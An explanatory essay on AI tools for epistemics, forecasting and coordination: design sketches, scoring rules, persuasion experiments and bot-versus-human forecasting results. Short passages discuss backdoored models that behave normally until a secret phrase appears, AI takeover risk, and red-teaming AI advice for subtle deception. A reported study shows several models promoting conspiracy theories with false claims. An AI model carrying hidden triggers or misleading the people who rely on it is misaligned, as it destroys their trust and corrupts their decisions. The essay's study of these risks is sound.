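# AI for epistemics and forecasting as a research and career priority

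## What is AI for epistemics, and who wants more people to work on it?

AI for epistemics is the work of building, measuring and spreading artificial intelligence tools that help people find out what is true or likely. Epistemics here means how well people and institutions form accurate beliefs, including in scientific research, forecasting, fact-checking and public debate. Examples of this work include a program that estimates the probability of an election result, a browser add-on that checks whether a study supports the sentence citing it, and a public test of which chatbots flatter their users.

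Most advocates of this work think that companies may soon build transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate most of the economically valuable tasks people do. They expect governments and companies to then face unusually weighty decisions with little time to make them, and they want good AI advice to be available before that happens. This makes the work a case of differential technology development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of tools for checking whether parties keep an agreement. If such tools came a few months sooner, AI developers might agree on critical safety commitments before anyone built the dangerous systems.

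Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) divides the field in two. Some projects improve AI's ability to find and judge information, relative to its other abilities, or measure that ability. Others work on whether the information spreads and whether people trust it as much as it deserves. This second group addresses problems such as people disbelieving an accurate forecaster or trusting a slanted chatbot.

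The field has no sharp boundaries. Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, also promotes tools aimed at specific dangers, such as software that automates AI safety research or detects new pathogens. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) puts these, epistemic tools and coordination tools in separate clusters. Coordination tools help groups negotiate, verify agreements or share limited information safely. Advocates usually discuss them alongside epistemic tools because they think people who know the facts may still fail to agree on a response.

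### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is a large part of the field partly because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance come true. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions.

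Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June. If it passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster with perfect foresight would score 0, and one who always answers 50% would score 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the error removes any reason to exaggerate. If such bills pass 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% to sound confident averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, for a true chance *p* and a stated chance *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes such rules for testing how well calibrated AI models are.

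Good forecasts need more than calibration. Suppose half of a hundred questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless and score 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% on fifty questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09. Scores from different question sets are hard to compare, though, because the *p*(1 − *p*) term depends on how uncertain the events were.

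Many questions people want advice on never resolve this way. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* contrasts forecasting with conceptual research, where it is hard to tell whether an explanation clarifies a problem or merely satisfies the reader. This difficulty grows across the tools below, which range from forecasts to moral reasoning.

### The kinds of tool

The most concrete catalogue is Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series of short proposals that describe what a user would see and how the software would produce it. Forethought expects some of the real technologies to look quite different from the sketches.

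Three of them come from Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness and concern what is happening and what may happen next. With forecasts on demand, a user types an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions, looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for recent evidence and returns probabilities. It also warns the user where the precise questions differ from what they probably meant. In February 2026 Forethought judged existing systems comparable to strong human forecasters but unevenly calibrated. It considered the uneven calibration a serious problem because past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions.

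Automated scenario planning starts from a situation and a possible action. AI models play the main actors, and another model acts as game master, deciding what follows from their choices. The system runs the exercise hundreds of times and reports the patterns. Any bias in the game master affects every run, and nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. A reader with experience in the field also objected, in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, that much of the value of scenario planning comes from making decision-makers sit in a room and think about the future, which automation would take away.

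Open-source intelligence, the analysis of public sources, deals with the present. A reader clicks on a news story and sees the likely incentives of the people in it, along with competing explanations and the evidence for each. It is limited by its lack of access to private information, which tends to matter most in the cases where readers most want help.

Other tools would check claims and sources. The social network X already attaches reader-written notes to misleading posts when people across the political spectrum find the notes helpful. Forethought proposes extending this to the whole web, with AI writing the notes and predicting which ones readers will accept. It estimates that this would cost roughly one to ten cents per post, a trivial amount if thousands of people read it. A more ambitious tool would mark manipulative or unsupported sentences in everything a person reads. At five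 model calls per sentence, an hour's reading would use about three million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies price their models) and cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. Other proposed tools would trace a claim through its citations to the original data, or test AI models themselves, for example by swapping the company named in a question to see whether a chatbot favours its own maker.

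Aids to deliberation help a person think a decision through. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes briefings that set out the options and trade-offs for a particular choice, and a coach that mostly asks questions and sometimes pushes back. It also describes "guardian angels", real-time aids that step in when someone is about to do something they would regret, such as sending an angry email. This category also includes AI help with moral and philosophical questions. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both list it, though 80,000 Hours calls it more speculative than the rest.

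Fast facilitation may be the coordination tool closest to practical use. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they agree and disagree, and then proposes and revises statements until one has broad support. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from 2024, already does a version of this. Other tools are further off, including AI negotiators, cheap arbitrators, and monitors that could confirm a rival's compliance without revealing its secrets. Forethought warns that these tools could also help firms fix prices or conspirators plan a coup.

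### One tool, step by step

Public figures seldom face consequences for being wrong, because few people keep a record of their claims. Reliability tracking, another of the sketches on checking claims, is a browser widget that would keep one. For example, it could record the claims a hypothetical head of a battery company has made in two hundred interviews and speeches.

The software first gathers those statements into a database. It then samples specific claims, records the date of each and sorts them by type. "We sold 40,000 units last year" is a statement of fact, "lithium will be cheaper by next summer" is a prediction, and "our new plant will open in March" is a promise. A language model grades each claim, checking the sales figure against the company's accounts, the prediction against later lithium prices and the promise against the day the plant opened. The software combines the grades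 into a rating for each type of claim, and can break them down by topic. Someone reading about this executive in a news article would see that the sales figures are accurate and the plants usually open late, and could click through to see how the software graded each claim.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person costs between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, and reports that early prototypes exist. It thinks most of the benefit would come from speakers changing their behaviour once they know they are being assessed.

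Grading speakers' claims is likely to fail first on vague ones, such as "Batteries are about to change everything", which has no date and no measure. Forethought's best guess is to grade several plausible readings and take a weighted average, but somebody has to choose the readings and the weights, and a speaker who is never precise may end up with a middling score that means very little. Predictions are also hard to grade, because an executive who says "probably" and turns out wrong has not necessarily judged badly, any more than the forecaster who scored 0.49 on the bill. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether someone's judgment is poor, and few public speakers give numbers.

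Disputed facts are harder still, and Forethought suggests that users could name the sources they trust, or that the widget could mark the subject as contested. Letting users choose their sources may keep them from rejecting the tool, but two voters with different sources could see opposite ratings of the same politician, who would then have less reason to fear either rating.

Random errors by the language model matter less than a consistent bias. A few dozen random wrong grades in a thousand will make everyone's rating less accurate by about the same amount, but a model that interpreted one party's promises more generously than the other's would skew every rating, and readers couldn't tell from the ratings alone.

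Speakers would also adapt, by saying only safe, banal things or deleting old posts, so Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. People with bad ratings would have good reason to attack the tool, set up a rival or sue. Open methods would help with all of these problems, but Forethought still thinks the social problems are bigger than the technical ones. That seems right, because earning a reputation for fairness among people who dislike the results takes much longer than improving the grading, which a clever engineer can do in a month.

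### Where the idea came from

The case for this work took shape over about two years.

- January 2024: Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, listed epistemics projects for a world in which transformative AI might arrive within about ten years.
- July 2024: Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, published an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast in which the researcher Carl Shulman described how trustworthy AI advisers could change government.
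- August 2024: Finnveden's essay for Forethought asked which projects would still matter after AI had improved further, and credited Shulman with many of its ideas.
- March 2025: in *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that helping people to rely nimbly on AI advice was among the most important things to work on.
- March 2025: Forethought argued that people could speed up protective AI tools without waiting for the market.
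- March 2025: Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, called for using AI labour to help solve the problem of keeping AI safe.
- September 2025: 80,000 Hours published its profile of the field as a career option.
- Early 2026: Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026), in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, announced the sketches on checking claims, and Forethought brought out most of the others.

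These people are closely connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. MacAskill works at Forethought, he and Finnveden are both thanked in the design sketches, and the 80,000 Hours profile draws heavily on Forethought's March 2025 article. They differ on how many people should do this work. Forethought suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on AI tools of this broad kind, including tools aimed at specific dangers. 80,000 Hours would like to see a few hundred people.

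### The thesis

The argument for more people joining the field has three steps: better advice would prevent large errors, people can make that advice available sooner, and extra workers can help do so without causing more harm than good.

The case for working on AI for epistemics needs all three claims. Leaders sometimes choose badly because they misjudge the facts. An honest adviser could help with that, but it would help much less when leaders understand the facts and their interests conflict. Even very valuable advice isn't a reason to change careers if AI companies are about to supply it anyway. That choice depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. The tools could also do harm. A forecasting system that helps a regulator see a crisis coming would also help a group planning to seize power, so a great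 deal depends on who gets the tools first.

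## Why might trustworthy AI advice matter so much?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman makes the fullest case that better advice would prevent large errors. The case centres on the COVID-19 pandemic, which Shulman thinks did more than $10 trillion of damage. At each stage, Shulman asks what people would have done with an AI adviser that was expert, honest and known to be honest.

### The COVID-19 example

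Before the outbreak, the adviser would mostly have argued for spending money. Specialists already knew that pandemics recur and that a coronavirus might well cause the next one. If a disaster on that scale had a 1% chance of starting each year, preventing it would be worth about $100 billion a year, which is roughly what Shulman thinks governments should have been willing to spend. The money could have bought sensors and surveillance networks that could identify a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

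Local officials there had reason to play the disease down, since causing a panic could end their careers. An AI adviser could have told them what made sense for the country as a whole, and following its advice would have protected them if the alarm proved false. The national leadership's own AI would have read local reports and newspapers and warned how badly an uncontrolled epidemic could damage the party. It could also have judged, while containment was still possible, whether contact tracing was good enough and how to fix it if not.

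In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control botched its COVID-19 test while preventing others from testing. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election. If he had asked an AI adviser how to get one sooner, it would have recommended challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to a virus to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. It would also have warned him of likely delays, including committees breaking for the weekend without making a decision. Shulman thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production before testing had finished, deserved at least ten times its budget. By his reckoning, European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

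Voters would also have had AI advisers. Many American conservatives came to distrust the vaccines, but they might have listened to a chatbot built by people they trusted. Shulman suggests they could have learned from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company, that refusing vaccination was killing conservatives disproportionately.

Much of the benefit of trustworthy AI advice would come from shifting blame. Politicians look foolish if they buy an untested vaccine that fails, but they are seldom blamed for the extra deaths caused by waiting. If everyone can see what a respected adviser recommends, politicians can point to that advice if they follow it and things go wrong, and they have to explain themselves if they ignore it.

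Experts made many of these points at the time. Shulman says that the people who best understood vaccine development tended to think it could go much faster, but politicians and the public couldn't easily tell who those people were. So an AI adviser would need to be credible more than brilliant. The example also relies on hindsight. In January 2020 an honest adviser could only have given probabilities, and in other years it would have warned about outbreaks that never became pandemics. Leaders might have stopped listening by the time a pandemic began.

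### Why rivals might accept the same answers

People would be foolish to take ChatGPT's advice on how to regulate OpenAI without some way to check whether the advice is biased toward the company. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman proposes that rival groups each train or audit their own model. Computer scientists on the left and the right would train models to predict events accurately, then use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to find what the model represents as true. Shulman expects the answers to agree, much as scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. A voter who didn't understand the technical work could still see that political opponents had reached the same result.

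Agreement between AI models is good evidence only if the models could have disagreed. Models trained on similar internet text may share the same mistakes, and two teams that start from one company's model will inherit its biases. Finnveden's essay for Forethought suggests having institutions with different political affiliations check a central project or train their own systems. Training separate systems protects better against shared errors but costs much more.

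Checking someone else's model is hard because the developer could have trained it to behave normally until somebody enters a secret phrase. Shulman doubts that a buyer could reliably find such a trap. The problem is worst early on, when one company or country may be far ahead. Rivals cannot build an equal model, and the leader won't hand over its own because the model gives it bargaining power. Shulman's partial remedy, still a research proposal, relies on arguments being easier to check than to find. The owner of a weaker model that it trusts could use that model to cross-examine the stronger one, under rules that make lies hard to sustain.

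The COVID-19 example depends on solving this problem. An official who can't tell an honest adviser from a rigged one can use either as an excuse, and whoever secretly controls a trusted adviser can influence everyone who relies on it.

### Mistakes that nobody wants to make

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden applies similar reasoning to AI itself, attributing most of the risk that AI systems will seize control from humans to "unforced errors". Nearly everyone with power opposes such a takeover, but Finnveden thinks many of them underestimate the danger. If people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, Finnveden's estimate of the chance of takeover would more than halve. Finnveden makes the same claim about human extinction, since powerful people don't want that either and could probably stop the few who do.

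The estimate is one researcher's judgment, not based on a model or data, and it assumes the danger is real enough that accurate beliefs would change what people do. Executives could also fully understand the danger and still race ahead, each fearing that a less careful rival would get there first.

Shulman expects any really advanced society to become technically capable of excellent forecasting and social science. Finnveden thinks where a society starts may still matter, though the essay calls the arguments for this less solid than those for the topic's importance. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but those with poor methods can't easily tell which methods are better. Both good and bad habits of judgment can therefore sustain themselves.

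Support for trustworthy AI advice may also be easier to win before anyone knows whom the advice will embarrass. A government that believes in its economic plan may welcome an independent AI review because it expects a good verdict, but it will probably find faults in the method once a draft of the review predicts that the plan will fail. This is a reason to set up rules and institutions while the tools are still too weak to threaten anyone.

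Timing matters in other ways too. AI companies could keep improving their models' forecasting and strategic analysis, or use those models almost entirely for technical research. If a government gets powerful AI analysis a year before the opposition, nobody can properly check the government's claims during that year.

### Less time to decide

In another interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argues that AI may produce a century of technological progress in a decade while human institutions keep making decisions at their usual speed. MacAskill illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. Only three months would then separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which took 13 days, would last just over one day. Robert Kennedy, who helped to manage the crisis, later said that if the American side had had only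 24 hours to decide, it would probably have acted much more aggressively.

AI advice could help because it would speed up along with the technology. MacAskill expects private companies to adopt it quickly and governments to lag because of data privacy, purchasing rules and doubts about handing political decisions to machines. Preparing governments might shorten that delay.

As MacAskill acknowledges, progress wouldn't speed up evenly, because drug trials and large construction projects take time. Kennedy's remark is evidence that haste makes leaders reckless, though it is only one participant's view in hindsight. It does not show that an adviser could have made up for the loss of twelve days. Some of that time went to exchanges with Moscow, which no adviser in Washington could have hurried.

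### Objections to Shulman's picture

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that some social questions may be unknowable, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, and that we understand disease and the economy better than people did 200 years ago. This is evidence that skill can improve, and AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on many questions. But Shulman pointed out that history offers few independent cases to learn from. A model can study what happened to a million workers, but there was only one 2008 recession. The hope that far more AI labour would settle the hardest political questions is conjecture.

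Wiblin also suggested that politics is about power, and that in 2020 the Democrats could have asked their own AI how to hurt Trump by delaying the vaccine. Shulman answered that many voters would be appalled by sabotage if they could see it, and that it usually works because the public blames the wrong people. If even 5% of voters used honest advice to work out who was responsible, they might swing elections. This too is conjecture, and the pandemic example is most convincing where a leader's interests matched the public's, as Trump's did on vaccine speed. Changing people's opinions also may not make them fairer to the other side. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages could moderate political attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how people treated their opponents.

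The objection that people won't listen to AI advice looks weaker than it did in 2024. Shulman replied that a president only needs an adviser that allies have built or checked, and doesn't have to convince everyone. Experiments since then suggest that ordinary people will listen too. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI than from a person. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations after the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even though little corrective evidence existed yet. Governments have similarly little evidence when a crisis begins.

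People may trust AI advice too readily. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants reasoning questions and an AI adviser that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the good adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the good adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. Shulman expects honest systems to earn trust through their track records, but political decisions rarely come with quick and clear feedback, so somebody would have to track how accurate the systems were and make sure people saw the results.

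The last objection, and the one Shulman takes most seriously, is about value lock-in, in which a set of values or beliefs becomes fixed and can no longer be corrected. Few people would pay for a service that openly lied to them, but many choose news that flatters their side. A religious or political believer could ask an AI for help in staying loyal, and gradually stop hearing anything that might change their mind. Cheap AI labour could also produce polished propaganda for views that now have almost no expert defenders, such as young-Earth creationism.

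Governments might impose the same thing on their own officials. Shulman notes that Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top of the Soviet system while thinking it was terrible in many ways. A regime that used AI to maximise its officials' loyalty would make it harder for someone like that to rise, and might end up with leaders who believed its propaganda. Shulman suggests studying how this could happen, so that rulers at least don't delude themselves by accident. He also suggests refusing to supply such regimes with models that would have this effect, though refusal would be less effective if anyone could download powerful models. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

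One experiment gives limited support to that optimism. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which researchers told an AI either to reinforce or to undermine a person's political view. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but showed no sign of being able to raise it. But Shulman worries about people who would choose a flattering AI themselves and use it for years, or live under a government that chose it for them.

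### Can AI change minds, and does the truth help?

The best-known experiment on deliberation tested the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had it draft and revise statements for small groups whose members had written their opinions on political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. These results are encouraging for AI mediation, although a group can become less divided by agreeing on something false.

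More recent work has focused on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate test, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

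The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups tested, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled. Their suspicion that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

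When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Persuasion also seems much weaker when people haven't set out to have a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

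Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world. That may be right, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. The weak result for stealth persuasion also matters to people building honest tools, because it suggests that a chatbot that mentions good evidence in passing will probably change few minds. Asking an AI for advice on a decision is closer to the open conversation, where influence was much larger and a dishonest adviser could do more harm.

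Advocates therefore care about asymmetric persuasion, meaning an AI's ability to convince people of true claims compared with its ability to convince them of anything. In 2024, Finnveden's essay for Forethought cited a test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of true things. Newer experiments give much less reason to expect that advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. An AI argued either for or against each participant's theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

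| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

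GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them until the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. That instruction made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories and barely changed how well it debunked them. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to argue in favour. More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Claude raised belief in the theories the most, but its share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok.

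The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely to produce very large changes of mind, and later corrections more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. People were also more careful about what they would share. The proportion willing to post in support of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after any model argued for it. The posts were mock ones, but this suggests that false beliefs may spread less easily from person to person than from a chatbot.

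Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them might help honest persuaders relative to dishonest ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on British political issues. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, but stopping it from using evidence did. The two studies covered different topics, so the comparison is only suggestive. An experiment that gave the same warning before both true and false arguments would be more informative.

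It looks like developers have to build in asymmetric persuasion, and so far they have done so unevenly. Instructing a model to be accurate is not enough, because it can mislead with true statements. In the conversations where Costello and colleagues' accuracy-constrained GPT-4o did argue for a conspiracy theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking each sentence would miss this. Shulman and Finnveden both suggest testing what people believe afterwards. If people answer factual questions about a subject less accurately after talking to an AI, it has probably misled them, even if everything it told them was true.

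## Can people bring these tools forward, or will they arrive anyway?

An honest AI adviser helps little if it arrives after the decisions it could have improved. Carlsmith explains why the timing may be tight, starting from three "security factors" that determine whether people can develop AI without losing control of it. Safety progress is the ability to make more capable AI safe. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular step in development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it.

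Two feedback loops then compete. In the first, companies use AI to build more capable AI, which speeds up the next round. In the second, people use AI they can safely control to strengthen the three factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI to strengthen the factors further. If only the first loop benefits from AI labour, Carlsmith expects companies to end up fairly quickly with systems nobody can control. The second loop can prevent this by making AI safe fast enough to keep up with the first, or by giving people the knowledge and agreements they need to slow the first down.

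Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI could radically improve the three factors but could not yet seize power, given the precautions in place. If developers can pause only briefly, pausing in this range may be worth more than pausing earlier, because AI could do so much safety work during the pause. But the sweet spot may not exist, because AI might become able to seize power before it becomes that useful. Or progress might be so fast that developers pass through the range almost at once.

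Epistemic tools mainly help with risk evaluation and capability restraint. A company could use forecasts to anticipate the effects of releasing a model, and tools for negotiation and verification could help rivals agree to slow down. Carlsmith suggests that AI may be able to help with coordination before it can do much alignment research (work on getting AI systems to behave as intended). That would be a reason to start on coordination tools early.

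But the essay gives forecasting and public debate only a few sentences. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important application, and he doubts that people focused on safety should try to improve society's general wisdom and institutions, because the effect on the risk of losing control is too diffuse. So the framework supports a tool that estimates the danger of a particular model much more strongly than it supports a general fact-checker. One commenter asked who would do the risk evaluation, how the results would reach decision-makers and why they would act on them. Carlsmith replied that this was too much detail for the framework, but anyone building such a tool would have to answer all three questions.

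### What a few months could change

Forethought argues that when AI is advancing quickly, even a small speed-up can matter if it makes a protective tool available before the danger it protects against. Suppose that in month 12 a company will have an AI system that can automate its own research, but a tool that can reliably estimate the risk of running such a system won't be ready until month 15. For three months, the company would have to make decisions about the system without a reliable risk estimate. Extra work that brought the tool forward by four months would make it ready in month 11, a month before the company needs it. A two-month speed-up would shorten the gap from three months to one.

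Nobody knows such dates in advance. A four-month speed-up changes the order only if the tool would otherwise have arrived within four months after the danger. If it was equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after, the chance of that is one in six. Adoption matters as much as invention. The month-11 tool would still be late if the company took two months to learn to trust it.

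This strategy is attractive partly because people can usually speed up a tool's development without anyone's permission, while delaying a dangerous technology more often requires rivals to agree.

### Would companies build them anyway?

All this assumes that extra work would make these tools arrive sooner. The best reason to doubt that is that companies can make money from the same abilities. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked what business model could support tools for finding the truth, and Carl Shulman replied that prediction overlaps with other abilities more than the question implied. An AI that writes software has to predict whether the program will crash when people use it, and an AI agent has to predict the results of its own actions. A company that wants useful agents will therefore develop much of this ability even if it has no interest in public debate.

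Some customers also pay for forecasts directly. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another founder told him their AI was beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it, but the accounts show why investors are interested.

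Forethought accepts much of this objection. It finds it hard to imagine anyone moving an important application forward by decades, and thinks the most obviously profitable ones may be sped up by only weeks or months. But AI is still attracting money and talent because there are more opportunities than people pursuing them. Forethought thinks it may be possible to speed up tools that are harder to imagine, or that few customers would pay for, by many months or even years. For example, a hedge fund will pay for better forecasts of interest rates, but has little reason to pay for an audit of whether a chatbot is as honest with a government's critics as with its ministers.

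A tool can also exist for a long time before the people who need it use it. Forethought suggests that better interfaces, privacy protection or a trusted brand could shorten the delay. Forecasting by skilled people is useful but never caught on widely. In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden guesses that this is because good forecasters can't easily outcompete experienced professionals, and professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since people are used to scoring AI with numbers and its advantages over human experts will eventually be large. Those advantages could still come too late for the decisions that advocates care about most.

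Finnveden proposes two tests for work that will last. The first comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods relying on more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. By this test, a system that writes and grades its own practice questions is a better project than a hand-written guide to predicting elections, because the system becomes more valuable as computing power gets cheaper, while the guide loses its value when the next model doesn't need it. The second test is whether industry will do the same thing better. For example, a small epistemics group shouldn't work on helping agents run for longer without help, because companies are already spending heavily on that.

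Work that fails both tests can still train people, build a record of accuracy and show officials what is coming. But the tests are a reason against many obvious projects, including many attempts to build a slightly better forecasting bot.

### Why forecasters are hard to train

As Shulman told Wiblin, history offers few independent cases to learn from, and its large events are connected. In one of his examples, a model is trained to make predictions about quantum mechanics as if from an earlier date. Correcting its answers also changes its estimate of whether nuclear weapons exist, so a later question about those weapons is no longer independent. A model would therefore learn much less from a million questions about the twentieth century than from the same number of unrelated questions.

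Researchers can get more data through past-casting, or testing a forecaster on past events while keeping the outcomes out of its data. This is difficult because even a model whose training data ends before an event may search for news and find an article updated after it. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues limited their system to a few websites with reliable dates, which, as Finnveden's essay for Forethought points out, shut it out of most of the web. A more thorough approach would train a model on text in chronological order and save copies along the way that haven't been trained on later events. Developers would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, and Finnveden didn't know whether it would make the model worse.

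Finnveden imagines training future forecasters differently depending on how soon the answers arrive:

- **Short range (such as tomorrow's news):** Some AI systems write questions about the next day's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and others read the paper and grade them. This produces enough data for a model to learn habits of judgment that nobody could put into words.
- **Medium range (1 to 12 months):** Answers are too scarce for that. Researchers instead tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they really do so, and teach later models the methods that scored best.
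- **Long range (over a year):** No answers are available to train on, so people have to judge the reasoning, using what they learned from medium-range questions. The lessons have to be ones that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy work poorly", and not a 100,000-word prompt that works for unknown reasons.

Finnveden also suggests having a team make the AI's medium-range advice as subtly misleading as possible, to test whether the people receiving it notice. If they don't, they should assume that a deceptive AI could also fool them with its long-range advice.

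### The forecasting record

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues' system came close to the combined forecast of competitive human forecasters. Since then, the cleanest comparison has come from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, both teams forecast the same 99 questions, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and American petrol prices. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also used other questions to pick the bot team, so that bots couldn't be selected for getting lucky on those 99.

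For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the probability that each team gave to what actually happened and calculates

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

If the bots gave 70% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 80%, the bots score −13.4. If the event didn't happen, the bots score +40.5, because they gave the true outcome 30% and the professionals gave it 20%. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. This rule penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

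| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%. In the individual rankings in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the top four forecasters were all people, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

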